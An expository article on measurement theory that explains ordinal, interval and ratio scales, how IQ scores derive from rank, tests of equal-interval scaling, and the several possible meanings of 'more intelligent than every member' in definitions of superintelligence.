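# Ranking and measuring intelligence: IQ, ordinal comparisons and what "more intelligent than every member" means

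## How does ranking intelligence differ from measuring it?

Intelligence, in the loose sense that psychologists and computer scientists share, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. The weakest claim comparing intelligence is an ordinal comparison, which ranks one system (a person, an animal, a machine or a group) above, below or level with another without specifying how far apart they are. A numerical measure assigns each system a number meant to represent its intelligence. Once people have these numbers, they subtract and divide them, describing the gap between two systems as wide or calling one twice as intelligent as the other.

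Whether numbers measure intelligence or only rank it depends on how people arrived at them. This question arises for IQ scores and for the argument that machines able to redesign themselves would set off an "intelligence explosion". We can answer it using measurement theory, which physicists and psychologists developed mostly for lengths, temperatures and sensations.

### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens introduced the vocabulary that most researchers now use. He proposed that measurement, in the broadest sense, means assigning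 numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, which differ in how far the numbers can be altered without losing information.

| Scale | What one can read from the numbers | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one swap | football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | the above, and greater or less | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals |
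| Interval | the above, and equal differences | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | the above, and equal ratios | ax, with a > 0 | length, weight |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale has a true zero, so ratios of its values are meaningful.

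Equal gaps between ranks on an ordinal scale can represent very different amounts. The Mohs scale ranks the hardness of minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 by which mineral scratches which. *From Ordinality to Quantity* compares it with the Vickers scale, which measures how far a mineral resists indentation, and reports that the first four Mohs grades all fall between zero and 500 on the Vickers scale, while neighbouring grades at the top lie about 500 apart. The Vickers method yields a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, so the limitation lies in the scratch test rather than in hardness itself.

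Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness. But he thought the better ones "try to approximate interval scales", and he saw no need to define what zero intelligence would mean.

### One ranking, many sets of numbers

Suppose that systems A, B and C score 10, 20 and 40 on a test, and that the scores are trustworthy only as a ranking. Any rescaling that keeps the systems in the same order then gives equally good scores. For example, we could replace each score x with −1/x. The table compares this rescaling with a few others.

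| New score | A | B | C | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| −1/x | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| log₁₀ x | 1 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 3x + 50 | 80 | 110 | 170 | 30 | 60 | 1.38 |
| 5x | 50 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 2 |

C ranks highest in every row. With the original scores, B looks twice as intelligent as A, and the step from B to C looks larger than the step from A to B. Under −1/x, the ratio of B to A falls to a half and the step from B to C is the smaller one. Under the logarithm, the steps are equal. The last two rows show which comparisons would hold on a stronger scale. If the scores formed an interval scale, only changes like 3x + 50 would be allowed, and "the step from B to C is twice the step from A to B" would remain true under them. "Twice as intelligent" needs a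 ratio scale because it remains true only when the scores are multiplied by a constant.

Rescaling can also reverse a comparison of averages. The mean of A and C is 25, which is higher than B's 20. After the change to −1/x, their mean is −0.0625, which is lower than B's −0.05. The median of the three is B under every order-preserving rescaling, which is why Stevens allowed medians for ordinal data and had doubts about means.

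The original scores are still accurate as a record of the test. If C solved 40 puzzles and B solved 20, C solved twice as many, because a count is a ratio scale. But it is doubtful that this shows C is twice as intelligent. A test with more hard puzzles might keep the three systems in the same order but space their scores quite differently.

### Total and partial orders

The example assumed that A, B and C can be ranked, which requires the relation "at least as intelligent as" to meet two conditions. It must be complete, meaning that for any two systems it holds in one direction or the other, or in both if they tie. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B is at least as intelligent as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes call a relation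 that meets both conditions a "weak order". Many writers call it a "total order", although mathematicians strictly keep that term for rankings without ties.

A partial order gives up completeness, so some pairs have no ranking. The usual example is dominance, where one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) applies this definition to language models, with accuracy and efficiency in place of tasks, and notes that any finite set of models has at least one that no other model dominates. There may well be several undominated models.

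Suppose system P scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in languages, system Q scores 50 and 90, and system R scores 40 and 45. P and Q both dominate R, but neither dominates the other. This does not make P and Q equal. If they were equal, raising P's mathematics score to 95 would place P above Q, but P still would not dominate Q, because Q is far better at languages. Adding up the scores would produce a ranking, but the order of P and Q would depend on how each score is weighted. Dominance also depends on which tasks are included. If the list gained a task at which R beats P, P would no longer dominate R.

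Real systems behave like P and Q, at least on single questions. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, looked at the right and wrong answers of 112 language models on ten benchmarks. On two collections of mathematics problems, higher-scoring models routinely missed problems that lower-scoring ones got right, which would not happen if one order held on every question.

Luck could explain part of this, since weak models sometimes guess correctly and strong ones sometimes make mistakes. A ranking by chance of success could still hold even if both happened often. But the researchers also fitted a standard statistical model that gives each language model a single ability score. On many questions the fitted chance of a right answer barely rose with ability, and on some it fell, which is harder to attribute to luck. The language models in the data are older than those of 2026, so the result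 is only weak evidence of how often the order of today's leading systems reverses from one question to another.

A single linear scale for capability might therefore not exist, as Perrier (2025) warns in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. As a practical response, *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) sets out to find the models that no other model dominates across several objectives, rather than a single winner.

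### When numbers can represent an order

Numbers represent an order if the higher-ranked system always gets the higher number and tied systems get the same one. One number per system can't represent a partial order in which some systems are incomparable, because any two real numbers can be compared, but a list of numbers per system, with one entry for each task, can.

A complete and transitive ranking of countably many systems can always be represented by numbers, with higher-ranked systems getting larger ones. "Countably many" means that the systems can be written in a list, possibly endless, that eventually reaches each of them. This covers every collection anyone will ever test, as well as the set of all possible computer programs. One way to assign the numbers is to list the systems in any order and give the first a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Each system's score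 is the sum of the weights of all the systems ranked below it. If X ranks above Y, X's sum includes every weight in Y's sum plus the weight of Y itself, so X scores higher.

The recipe also shows that the resulting numbers mean little beyond their order. Listing the three systems above as A, B, C gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1/2 and 3/4, while listing them as C, B, A gives them scores of 0, 1/8 and 3/8. The ranking is the same, but the larger gap has moved from the lower pair to the upper one only because the names were listed in a different order.

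A ranking of uncountably many systems can't always be represented by numbers. Suppose that systems have two abilities, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, and that the second ability only breaks ties in the first. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it has no numerical representation. Each value of the first ability would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the systems that differ only in the second, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are uncountably many values of the first ability and only countably many fractions. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, credit Georg Cantor with the general condition, from 1895. A complete and transitive order has a numerical representation exactly when it contains a countable subset dense enough to separate the rest. Any two representations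 of the same order are then order-preserving rescalings of each other, and the order gives no basis for preferring one.

The word "ordinal" has a separate meaning in set theory, where ordinal numbers extend counting beyond 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers to ω, then ω + 1, and so on. They label positions in sequences that may be infinitely long, and some proposals for measuring artificial agents use them as scores. An ordinal comparison, in the sense of a statement of rank, does not involve them.

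### What equal steps require

An interval scale requires ranking the steps between systems as well as the systems themselves. Some procedure must determine whether the step from A to B is larger than, smaller than or equal to the step from C to D. Luce and Suppes set out the conditions these judgments must satisfy. The ranking of steps must be complete and transitive, and steps must add up consistently. If the step from X to Y is at least as large as the one from X′ to Y′, and the step from Y to Z is at least as large as the one from Y′ to Z′, then the whole step from X to Z must be at least as large as the one from X′ to Z′. Further technical conditions require, in effect, that there be enough systems to fill in the gaps and that no step be infinitely small compared with another. If all these conditions hold, one can assign the systems numbers whose differences match the steps, and only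 the zero and the unit are a matter of choice.

Physical quantities such as length are easier to measure. Two rods laid end to end have a combined length equal to the sum of their lengths, so one can count copies of a unit and obtain a ratio scale. Luce and Suppes listed intelligence, along with utility, loudness and hunger, among the attributes for which nobody had found a suitable way of joining things.

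They were more hopeful about what they call conjoint measurement, which works from trade-offs between two factors that jointly produce an effect. For a test, the factors could be the system's ability and the task's difficulty, and the effect could be the chance of success. The method requires that a system that does better than another on one task does better on every task, and the crossovers among language models cast doubt on this. It also requires trade-offs to cancel. If system a does as well on task z as system c does on task y, and c does as well on x as b does on z, then a must do as well on x as b does on y. When these and a few further conditions hold, both factors get interval scales without anyone having to join things end to end.

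Such conditions are useful because a scale can fail them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which scores AI systems with the help of a reference language model, describes a check of this kind. If the scores are on a ratio scale, changing the reference model should only multiply them all by a constant, as converting kelvin to rankine does. An added offset, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, would be evidence against a ratio scale. Intending to build a ratio scale is weaker evidence than passing such a check. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) designs its scales for AI as ratio scales, but its written rubrics distinguish only ordered levels from 0 to 5.

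### The dispute over Stevens's scheme

Stevens's definition of measurement was never generally accepted. The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the British committee, held that order alone is not enough to justify assigning numbers. Luce and Suppes agree with Campbell that the rules for assigning numbers need testable empirical grounds, whereas Stevens would accept any consistent rule. But they reject Campbell's view that only joining things together can provide those grounds. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, takes measurement to be the estimation of ratios between a magnitude and a unit, and on that view ranking intelligence does not measure it.

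Statisticians have a more practical complaint. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine average ordinal scores even though textbooks forbid it. *On Measurement Scales* cites this mismatch as a reason to think the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too crude. Stevens himself admitted that these "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson deny that scale type is a fixed property of data. They describe a reception where the winning raffle ticket was number 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, using the number as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. A man with ticket 56, taking the numbers as order of arrival, concluded that he had come too early to win. They also repeat the statistician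 John Tukey's warning that reducing a scale with slightly unequal steps to a ranking throws away a lot of information.

This is a good case against using scale types to forbid calculations in advance, but it gives much less support to reading amounts off a ranking alone. The guest could estimate attendance because she knew that the hosts had handed out tickets in sequence, starting from 1. Similarly, Tukey's nearly even scale is useful only if there is some reason to believe that its steps are nearly even. To claim that B is twice as intelligent as A, we would need to know that the scores have a true zero and at least roughly equal steps. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend this kind of check, in which the researcher draws the conclusion first and then asks whether the data could plausibly support the type of scale it requires.

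## Is an IQ score a rank or an amount?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a person's overall score on a set of mental tasks such as defining words, doing arithmetic and completing patterns. Test publishers calculate it from the person's rank among others of the same age, though people speak of gaining five IQ points much as they would of gaining five kilograms. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether each point also represents the same amount of ability.

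### From mental age to the bell curve

In 1905 the French researchers Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test meant to pick out schoolchildren with intellectual disabilities. A child who passed the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, and nothing harder, had a "mental age" of six. The German psychologist William Stern later suggested dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University used this quotient in his American version of the test, published in 1916:

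IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ chronological age

An eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old therefore had an IQ of 125. The quotient is a ratio of ages. A four-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old would score 200, but would be twice as intelligent as a typical four-year-old only if ability started from zero at birth and grew by the same amount every year.

The formula also doesn't work for adults, because test performance stops improving with age. A 40-year-old would need a mental age of 60 to score 150, but typical 60-year-olds do no better on the tests than typical 40-year-olds.

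David Wechsler, an American psychologist whose first test appeared in 1939, popularised the method that the major tests now use. The publisher gives the test to a norming sample, a large group that resembles the population at each age. For each raw score, the publisher works out the share p of the age group that scored lower, then finds the point on a standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has the same share to its left. Multiplying that point by 15 and adding 100 gives the IQ:

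IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ stands for looking up the point on the curve. Many tests convert each subtest score separately before combining the scores, but the principle is the same. The table shows the conversion for an invented test of 40 puzzles.

| Puzzles solved | Share of the norming sample below | Standard deviations from the mean | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | −1 | 85 |
| 30 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
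| 34 | 84% | +1 | 115 |
| 36 | 98% | +2 | 130 |

Each row is 15 IQ points above the last, but moving up a row takes ten more puzzles, then four, then two. The scoring method produces the bell curve, so IQs would follow much the same curve even if the raw scores bunched near the top or formed two separate humps. If the publisher squared every raw score before converting it to an IQ, nobody's IQ would change, because the calculation uses only the order of the scores.

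Percentile ranks contain the same information as IQ scores, but with different spacing between scores. Someone who rises 15 points from 100 to 115 overtakes 34% of the population, while someone who rises 15 points from 130 to 145 overtakes about 2%.

An IQ is also a rank within a particular group on a particular test. Raw performance has risen by roughly three IQ points a decade since the early twentieth century, and publishers periodically reset the average to 100, so a score of 100 on old norms reflects a weaker performance than 100 on new ones. Different tests also sometimes rank the same people differently. In one comparison of children's tests, one pupil scored 125 on the KABC-II and 110 on the WISC-III, while another scored 116 and 127.

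### How high IQ can go

Because the score encodes rank, each IQ corresponds to a degree of rarity.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |

If someone could rank all eight billion people alive, the person at the top would have an IQ of about 195. A population of 100 billion would raise the top score only to about 201.

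On real tests, the evidence runs out much sooner. The publisher of the DAS-II, a test for children aged two and a half to seventeen, normed it on 3,480 children, and its scores go up to 170. If the sample was spread evenly, it had about 225 children for each year of age, and the best of 225 corresponds to an IQ of about 139. Only one child in 650,000 should reach 170. The publisher can pool neighbouring ages, but the highest scores must still come mostly from extending the assumed curve beyond the scores of the children tested.

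This is why nobody can score 500, however many questions they get right, as the AI researcher Togelius (2023) points out in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*. A machine with an "IQ" of 6,455 would be about 424 standard deviations above the mean. On the normal curve, the chance of a person scoring that high is one in a number with nearly 39,000 digits. No population could be large enough to give the figure its usual meaning, and a machine that beat every human on the test would only have shown that it ranks first.

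*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes a passage from the book about an AI with an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom, a philosopher, writes that we would have "no idea of what such an AI could actually do". It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it could consist of special-purpose algorithms for solving IQ questions and little else. So the score would be uninformative even if the IQ scale could be extended that far.

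The scale's zero point is just as arbitrary. An IQ of 0 is 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, a rank of about one in 77 billion, and does not mean an absence of intelligence. An IQ of 140 is therefore not twice an IQ of 70. If publishers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, people with those IQs would score 767 and 300.

### The argument over equal steps

Most psychologists would readily stop saying that one person is "twice as intelligent" as another, but they would be more reluctant to stop comparing differences between scores. Those comparisons require an interval scale, so the step from an IQ of 70 to 85 would have to represent the same difference in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

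One defence of the bell curve is that ability may really be normally distributed. If ability is the sum of many small, independent influences, the central limit theorem implies that it should be roughly normal in the population. Fitting the scores to a normal curve would then recover the real spacing. IQ scores cannot confirm this, because they would look normal however ability was distributed. Checking it would require a scale of ability already known to have equal steps.

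The economists Bond and Lang (2012) are not persuaded that ability must be normally distributed. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, they observe that many of their colleagues equate earnings with skill, and that earnings are very skewed.

Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, object to treating the standard deviation as a unit. A unit such as the kelvin is a fixed amount of temperature that other amounts can be compared with, whereas a standard deviation describes how much the members of the norming sample differ from each other. If the sample were more varied, the same performance would earn a score closer to 100.

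They criticize a method of diagnosing learning disabilities from the differences between one child's scores, where small differences can decide whether the child gets help. Subtests often use a coarser scale than IQ, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A child who scores 8 may be anywhere from the 21st to the 30th percentile, equivalent to an IQ from 88 to 92. The method treats an IQ of 90 as an important boundary, and a child with that subtest score could fall on either side of it.

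The Australian psychologist Joel Michell criticises psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, more broadly. He argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that a science becomes pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously testing it and doesn't recognise the omission. In psychometrics, that hypothesis is that psychological attributes are quantities and not merely ordered. Michell's earlier *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* attributes the omission partly to psychologists adopting a definition of measurement that left them nothing to test.

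### Rasch models and conjoint measurement

Defenders of psychological measurement reply that they do have ways to test it. Their favourite is a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and relates them to the chance P of a right answer:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has even odds. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the first raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% and the second raises it to 88%. The difference between two people's log-odds is the same for every question, because the question's difficulty cancels out. If real answers follow this pattern, a one-unit difference in θ means the same change in log-odds everywhere on the scale. The zero is still arbitrary,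 because adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the odds unchanged.

Checking whether people's answers fit the Rasch model tests the idea that ability is a quantity, but only together with the model's other assumptions. If people answered with no randomness, passing every question below their level and failing every question above it, their answers would rank them but give no information about the distances between them. In a Rasch scale, all the information about distance comes from how gradually a person's success rate falls as the questions get harder, along with the assumption that it follows a logistic curve.

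Conjoint measurement, the approach that made Luce and Suppes hopeful, uses only the order of the success rates and does not need the curve. Researchers check whether they can assign numbers to ability and easiness whose sums fall in that order. The table below gives invented success rates for three groups of people on three questions.

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
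| Weakest group | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Middle group | 35% | 55% | 80% |
| Strongest group | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The ranking is consistent, since the groups come in the same order on every question and the questions come in the same order for every group. But no interval scale of this additive kind fits the table. Let w, m and s be the abilities of the weakest, middle and strongest groups, and H, M and E the easiness of the hard, medium and easy questions. The weakest group does better on the medium question than the middle group does on the hard one (40% against 35%), so w + M must be greater than m + H. The middle group does better on the easy question than the strongest group does on the medium one (80% against 75%), so m + E must be greater than s + M. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling m and M gives w + E greater than s + H. The weakest group should therefore do better on the easy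 question than the strongest group does on the hard one, but it does worse (50% against 60%).

The table breaks double cancellation, the rule that trade-offs must cancel. Single cancellation is the rule that the groups must keep the same order on every question. If data clearly break either rule, those groups and questions cannot be placed on an additive scale, but satisfying both rules does not prove that an interval scale exists.

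Some of Rasch's supporters think fitting the model is too easy a test. Stenner, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Rasch models*, call Rasch analysis without a theory of the ability "a black box". Stenner worked for MetaMetrics, which sells reading measures, so he had a stake in the matter, but he and his colleagues propose a demanding standard. A theory of reading, for example, should predict how much harder a text must be to keep the share of right answers the same after a given gain in reading ability. Researchers can then compare that prediction with readers' actual results.

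### Do real answers pass?

Success rates in real data contain chance errors, so a few violations are not proof that the cancellation conditions fail. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) improved a statistical check that allows for these errors. The check groups test-takers by total score and draws thousands of small tables like the one above, each with three groups and three questions. For each success rate, it calculates a range of values compatible with the cancellation conditions and counts a violation if the observed rate falls outside that range.

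Domingue applied the check to a reading test designed to have equal steps. Student and Read (2025) report in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* that violations were more than twice as common as in simulated answers that followed the Rasch model.

Domingue's simulations used 15,000 test-takers, far more than most psychologists can recruit, so Student and Read tried the check on smaller samples. They simulated 50-question tests, some of which followed the Rasch model and some of which clearly did not. With 250 test-takers, the check flagged only 6% of the data sets that did not follow the model. With 1,000, it flagged 97% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the data sets that did follow it.

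They then analyzed the answers of 1,000 students to 24 mathematics questions from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test, which is used for university admission. The violation rate was 8.1%. In 100 simulated data sets that matched the test but followed the Rasch model, the average was 5.4% and the highest was 6.9%. The researchers concluded that a Rasch scale for these answers would not have equal steps. The usual statistics for checking fit to the Rasch model had shown no problem, so a good fit on those statistics is poor evidence of an interval scale.

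Neither of these is an IQ test, and nobody had designed the Swedish one to have equal steps. Guessing can also cause violations. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* argues that any scale will fail the cancellation tests if the sample is large enough, because no behaviour depends on one trait and nothing else. This is a fair point, and it makes the size of a failure more interesting than the fact that a scale failed. In his 2012 dissertation, Domingue simulated how the distortion would affect comparisons of schools and of educational programmes, and found small effects.

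### When the spacing matters

The other common defence of treating IQ as an amount is that it predicts outcomes. Scores correlate with school grades, job performance and income, which is good evidence that the tests capture something useful. But it is weak evidence that the steps between scores are equal, because correlations barely change when the spacing of the scores changes.

Suppose each 15-point step in IQ represents an increase in intelligence one and a half times as large as the step below it. The step from 130 to 145 is then 2.25 times as large as the step from 100 to 115. If IQ and some outcome follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.50, replacing IQ scores with these amounts of intelligence lowers the correlation only to 0.48. Beaujean and colleagues likewise expect that treating ordinal scores as interval scores does little harm to correlations but much more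 harm to comparisons of one person's scores.

Comparisons of change can be very sensitive to the choice of scale. Bond and Lang studied the gap in average reading scores between black and white children in the United States, which earlier research had found to widen during the first years of school. They used the CNLSY, which follows the children of women in an older survey, and the ECLS-K, which follows a national sample of children who started kindergarten in 1998. In each grade, they divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of that grade's scores. They looked for ways to rescale the scores that kept their order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible between kindergarten and third grade, when children are about nine.

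| Survey | Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY | Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |
| ECLS-K | Published | 0.40 | about 0.75 | about +0.35 |
| ECLS-K | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K | Most growth | 0.11 | about 0.73 | +0.62 |

Every scale in the table keeps all the children in the same order, but in the CNLSY, the gap more than doubles on the published scale and nearly disappears on another.

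The extreme CNLSY scales are implausible measures of reading ability because they have long flat stretches and a few sudden jumps. Bond and Lang therefore also looked for smooth rescalings that made early scores better predictors of later ones. For the CNLSY, they chose the scales that maximized the correlation between a vocabulary test at age three and the kindergarten reading test. The correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, but on the new reading scale the gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. The third-grade figure is uncertain because about 18% of third-graders scored above the top kindergarten score, where there were no data to guide the rescaling. The ECLS-K results were more stable, and the gap still widened by third grade on most of the scales chosen for prediction. Bond and Lang attribute all of the gap's growth up to first grade, and some of its later growth, to the choice of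 scale.

Some conclusions can still hold after scores are rescaled. In the ECLS-K, the third-grade gap was at least half a standard deviation on all three scales in the table, so the choice among them affects how much the gap grows but not whether it exists in third grade.

Order-preserving rescaling cannot change percentile ranks, but Bond and Lang point out that anyone who averages them has chosen a scale on which overtaking the same number of people always counts as the same improvement. Penney (2017) proposes another way of standardising scores that such rescaling also leaves unchanged, and argues that it has equal steps under fairly weak assumptions.

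Another solution is to tie the scores to something that already has units. In a follow-up paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the Black-white gap was large but roughly constant from grade to grade, and a few measures of family background explained most of it. The steps on this scale are equal in years of schooling, but a scale based on income could space the same test scores quite differently.

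## What does "more intelligent than every member" mean?

"More intelligent than every member of the group" has several possible meanings, because people and machines have separate scores on many tasks, and the person who is best at one task is often mediocre at another. A machine can satisfy some of these meanings and fail others. If intelligence were a single number, the phrase would mean having a higher number than the group's top scorer. Most definitions of superintelligence contain a version of the phrase, including one in a US bill that would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

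### Three people and a machine

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cai and a machine take the same three tests.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Cai | 45 | 50 | 95 | 63.3 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The machine has the highest average, and it beats each person on two of the three tasks. But Ana beats it on task 1, Ben on task 2 and Cai on task 3, so it is not the best at any task and does not dominate anyone. The next table gives four meanings of the phrase and applies them to the machine.

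| Meaning | What it needs besides the order on each task | Does the machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a higher overall score than each member | Scores that one can add across tasks, and a weight for each task | Yes, if one averages these scores |
| It is better than each member on most tasks | A way of counting tasks | Yes |
| It dominates each member | Nothing | No |
| It is better than the best member at each task | Nothing | No |

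A machine that beats the best member at each task qualifies in all four senses. Otherwise, a machine can have the highest average without beating every member on most tasks, or the reverse. A machine scoring 100, 49 and 49 would have a higher average than anyone in the group, but Cai would beat it on two of the three tasks. If a machine scored 51 on everything, it would beat each person on two of the three tasks despite having the lowest average.

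Dominating every member is almost as hard as beating the best member at each task. A machine must at least match Ana's 90 on task 1, and Ben's 85 and Cai's 95 on the other two tasks. The only difference is that ties are enough for dominance. A machine scoring exactly 90, 85 and 95 would dominate all three people without beating the best of them at any task.

The machine's lead in the average depends on the spacing of the scores. If the scores are reliable only as a ranking on each task, we can divide every score up to 80 by four and leave scores of 85 and above unchanged.

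| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 10 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Ben | 12.5 | 85 | 11.25 | 36.25 |
| Cai | 11.25 | 12.5 | 95 | 39.6 |
| Machine | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Everyone keeps the same rank on every task, but the machine's average falls from the highest to the lowest. The new spacing might even be better for tests on which anyone who had studied could get 80 but only someone with original ideas could get 85. The change doesn't affect the other three meanings, which use only the ranking on each task.

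### "Every person" and "most tasks"

The sentence "the machine is better than every person on most tasks" is ambiguous. It can mean that for every person, the machine is better than that person on most tasks. The machine in the example meets this standard, because it can lose to each opponent on a different task. The sentence can also mean that on most tasks, the machine is better than every person. The machine falls far short of this standard, because there is no task on which it beats everyone.

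In a large group, the difference can be extreme. If 1,000 people are each the best at a different one of 1,000 tasks, and a machine comes second on all of them, the machine beats each person on 999 tasks without being the best at any. An employer who wanted the best performer for each task would never choose the machine, but one who had to give all the work to a single applicant probably would.

In a small group, success against individuals can guarantee some success against everyone at once. If a machine beats each of n people on a share s of the tasks, it fails to beat each person on a share 1 − s, so it beats all n people on at least 1 − n(1 − s) of the tasks. With two people and a share of 60%, that minimum is 20%. With three people and a share of two-thirds, as in the example, it is zero. For eight billion people, the formula guarantees nothing unless the machine fails against each person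 on fewer than one task in eight billion. People's strengths overlap, so a real machine would probably do better than this worst case, but its record against individuals wouldn't show how much better.

Who does better on "most tasks" also depends on how one counts the tasks. If an examiner replaced task 1 with three similar tasks, and Ana scored 90 and the machine 80 on each, Ana would beat the machine on three of the five tasks, even though neither's abilities had changed.

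### A group with no most intelligent member

A machine can be more intelligent than every member of a group that has no most intelligent member, so "more intelligent than every member" does not always mean "more intelligent than the most intelligent member". Suppose we compare people by who wins on most of three tasks. Ana beats Ben (on tasks 1 and 3), Ben beats Cai (on tasks 1 and 2), and Cai beats Ana (on tasks 2 and 3). Everyone loses to someone, so none of them is the most intelligent, but a machine could still beat all three.

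Voters' rankings of candidates can produce the same kind of cycle, which is one of the difficulties behind Arrow's theorem on combining rankings. Dominance can also leave a group without a top member. None of the three people dominates another, but a machine scoring 95, 90 and 100 would dominate all three.

"More intelligent than every member" and "more intelligent than the most intelligent member" mean the same thing if the ranking is complete and transitive. A finite group then has a top member, or several who tie, and anything that ranks above the top member also ranks above everyone else. Someone who defines a machine by comparison with "the most intelligent human" therefore assumes more about intelligence than someone who compares it with each human in turn.

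### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good published an influential definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes it and adds two grades of his own, AI+ and AI++. Bostrom gave a definition in the late 1990s, reworded it in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), and changed it again in his later book of the same title.

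In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted their demand in his draft bill, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*.

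| Definition | Compared with | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Bostrom, late 1990s | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom, 2009 | The best human brains | Every significant cognitive domain | Vastly |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
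| Chalmers's AI+ | The most intelligent human | Whatever the measure of intelligence covers | Any amount |
| Chalmers's AI++ | The most intelligent human | Whatever the measure of intelligence covers | At least the gap between that human and a mouse |
| Statement, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |

### Which people?

Good's phrase "any man however clever" could include hypothetical people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and nobody can test a machine against them. Bostrom's "best human brains" are real, but the phrase could mean the same few people in every field or the leading specialists in each one. To surpass the specialists in the example, a machine would have to beat scores of 90, 85 and 95. If the best brain overall is the one with the highest average, it is Cai's, and the machine beats Cai on two of the three tasks.

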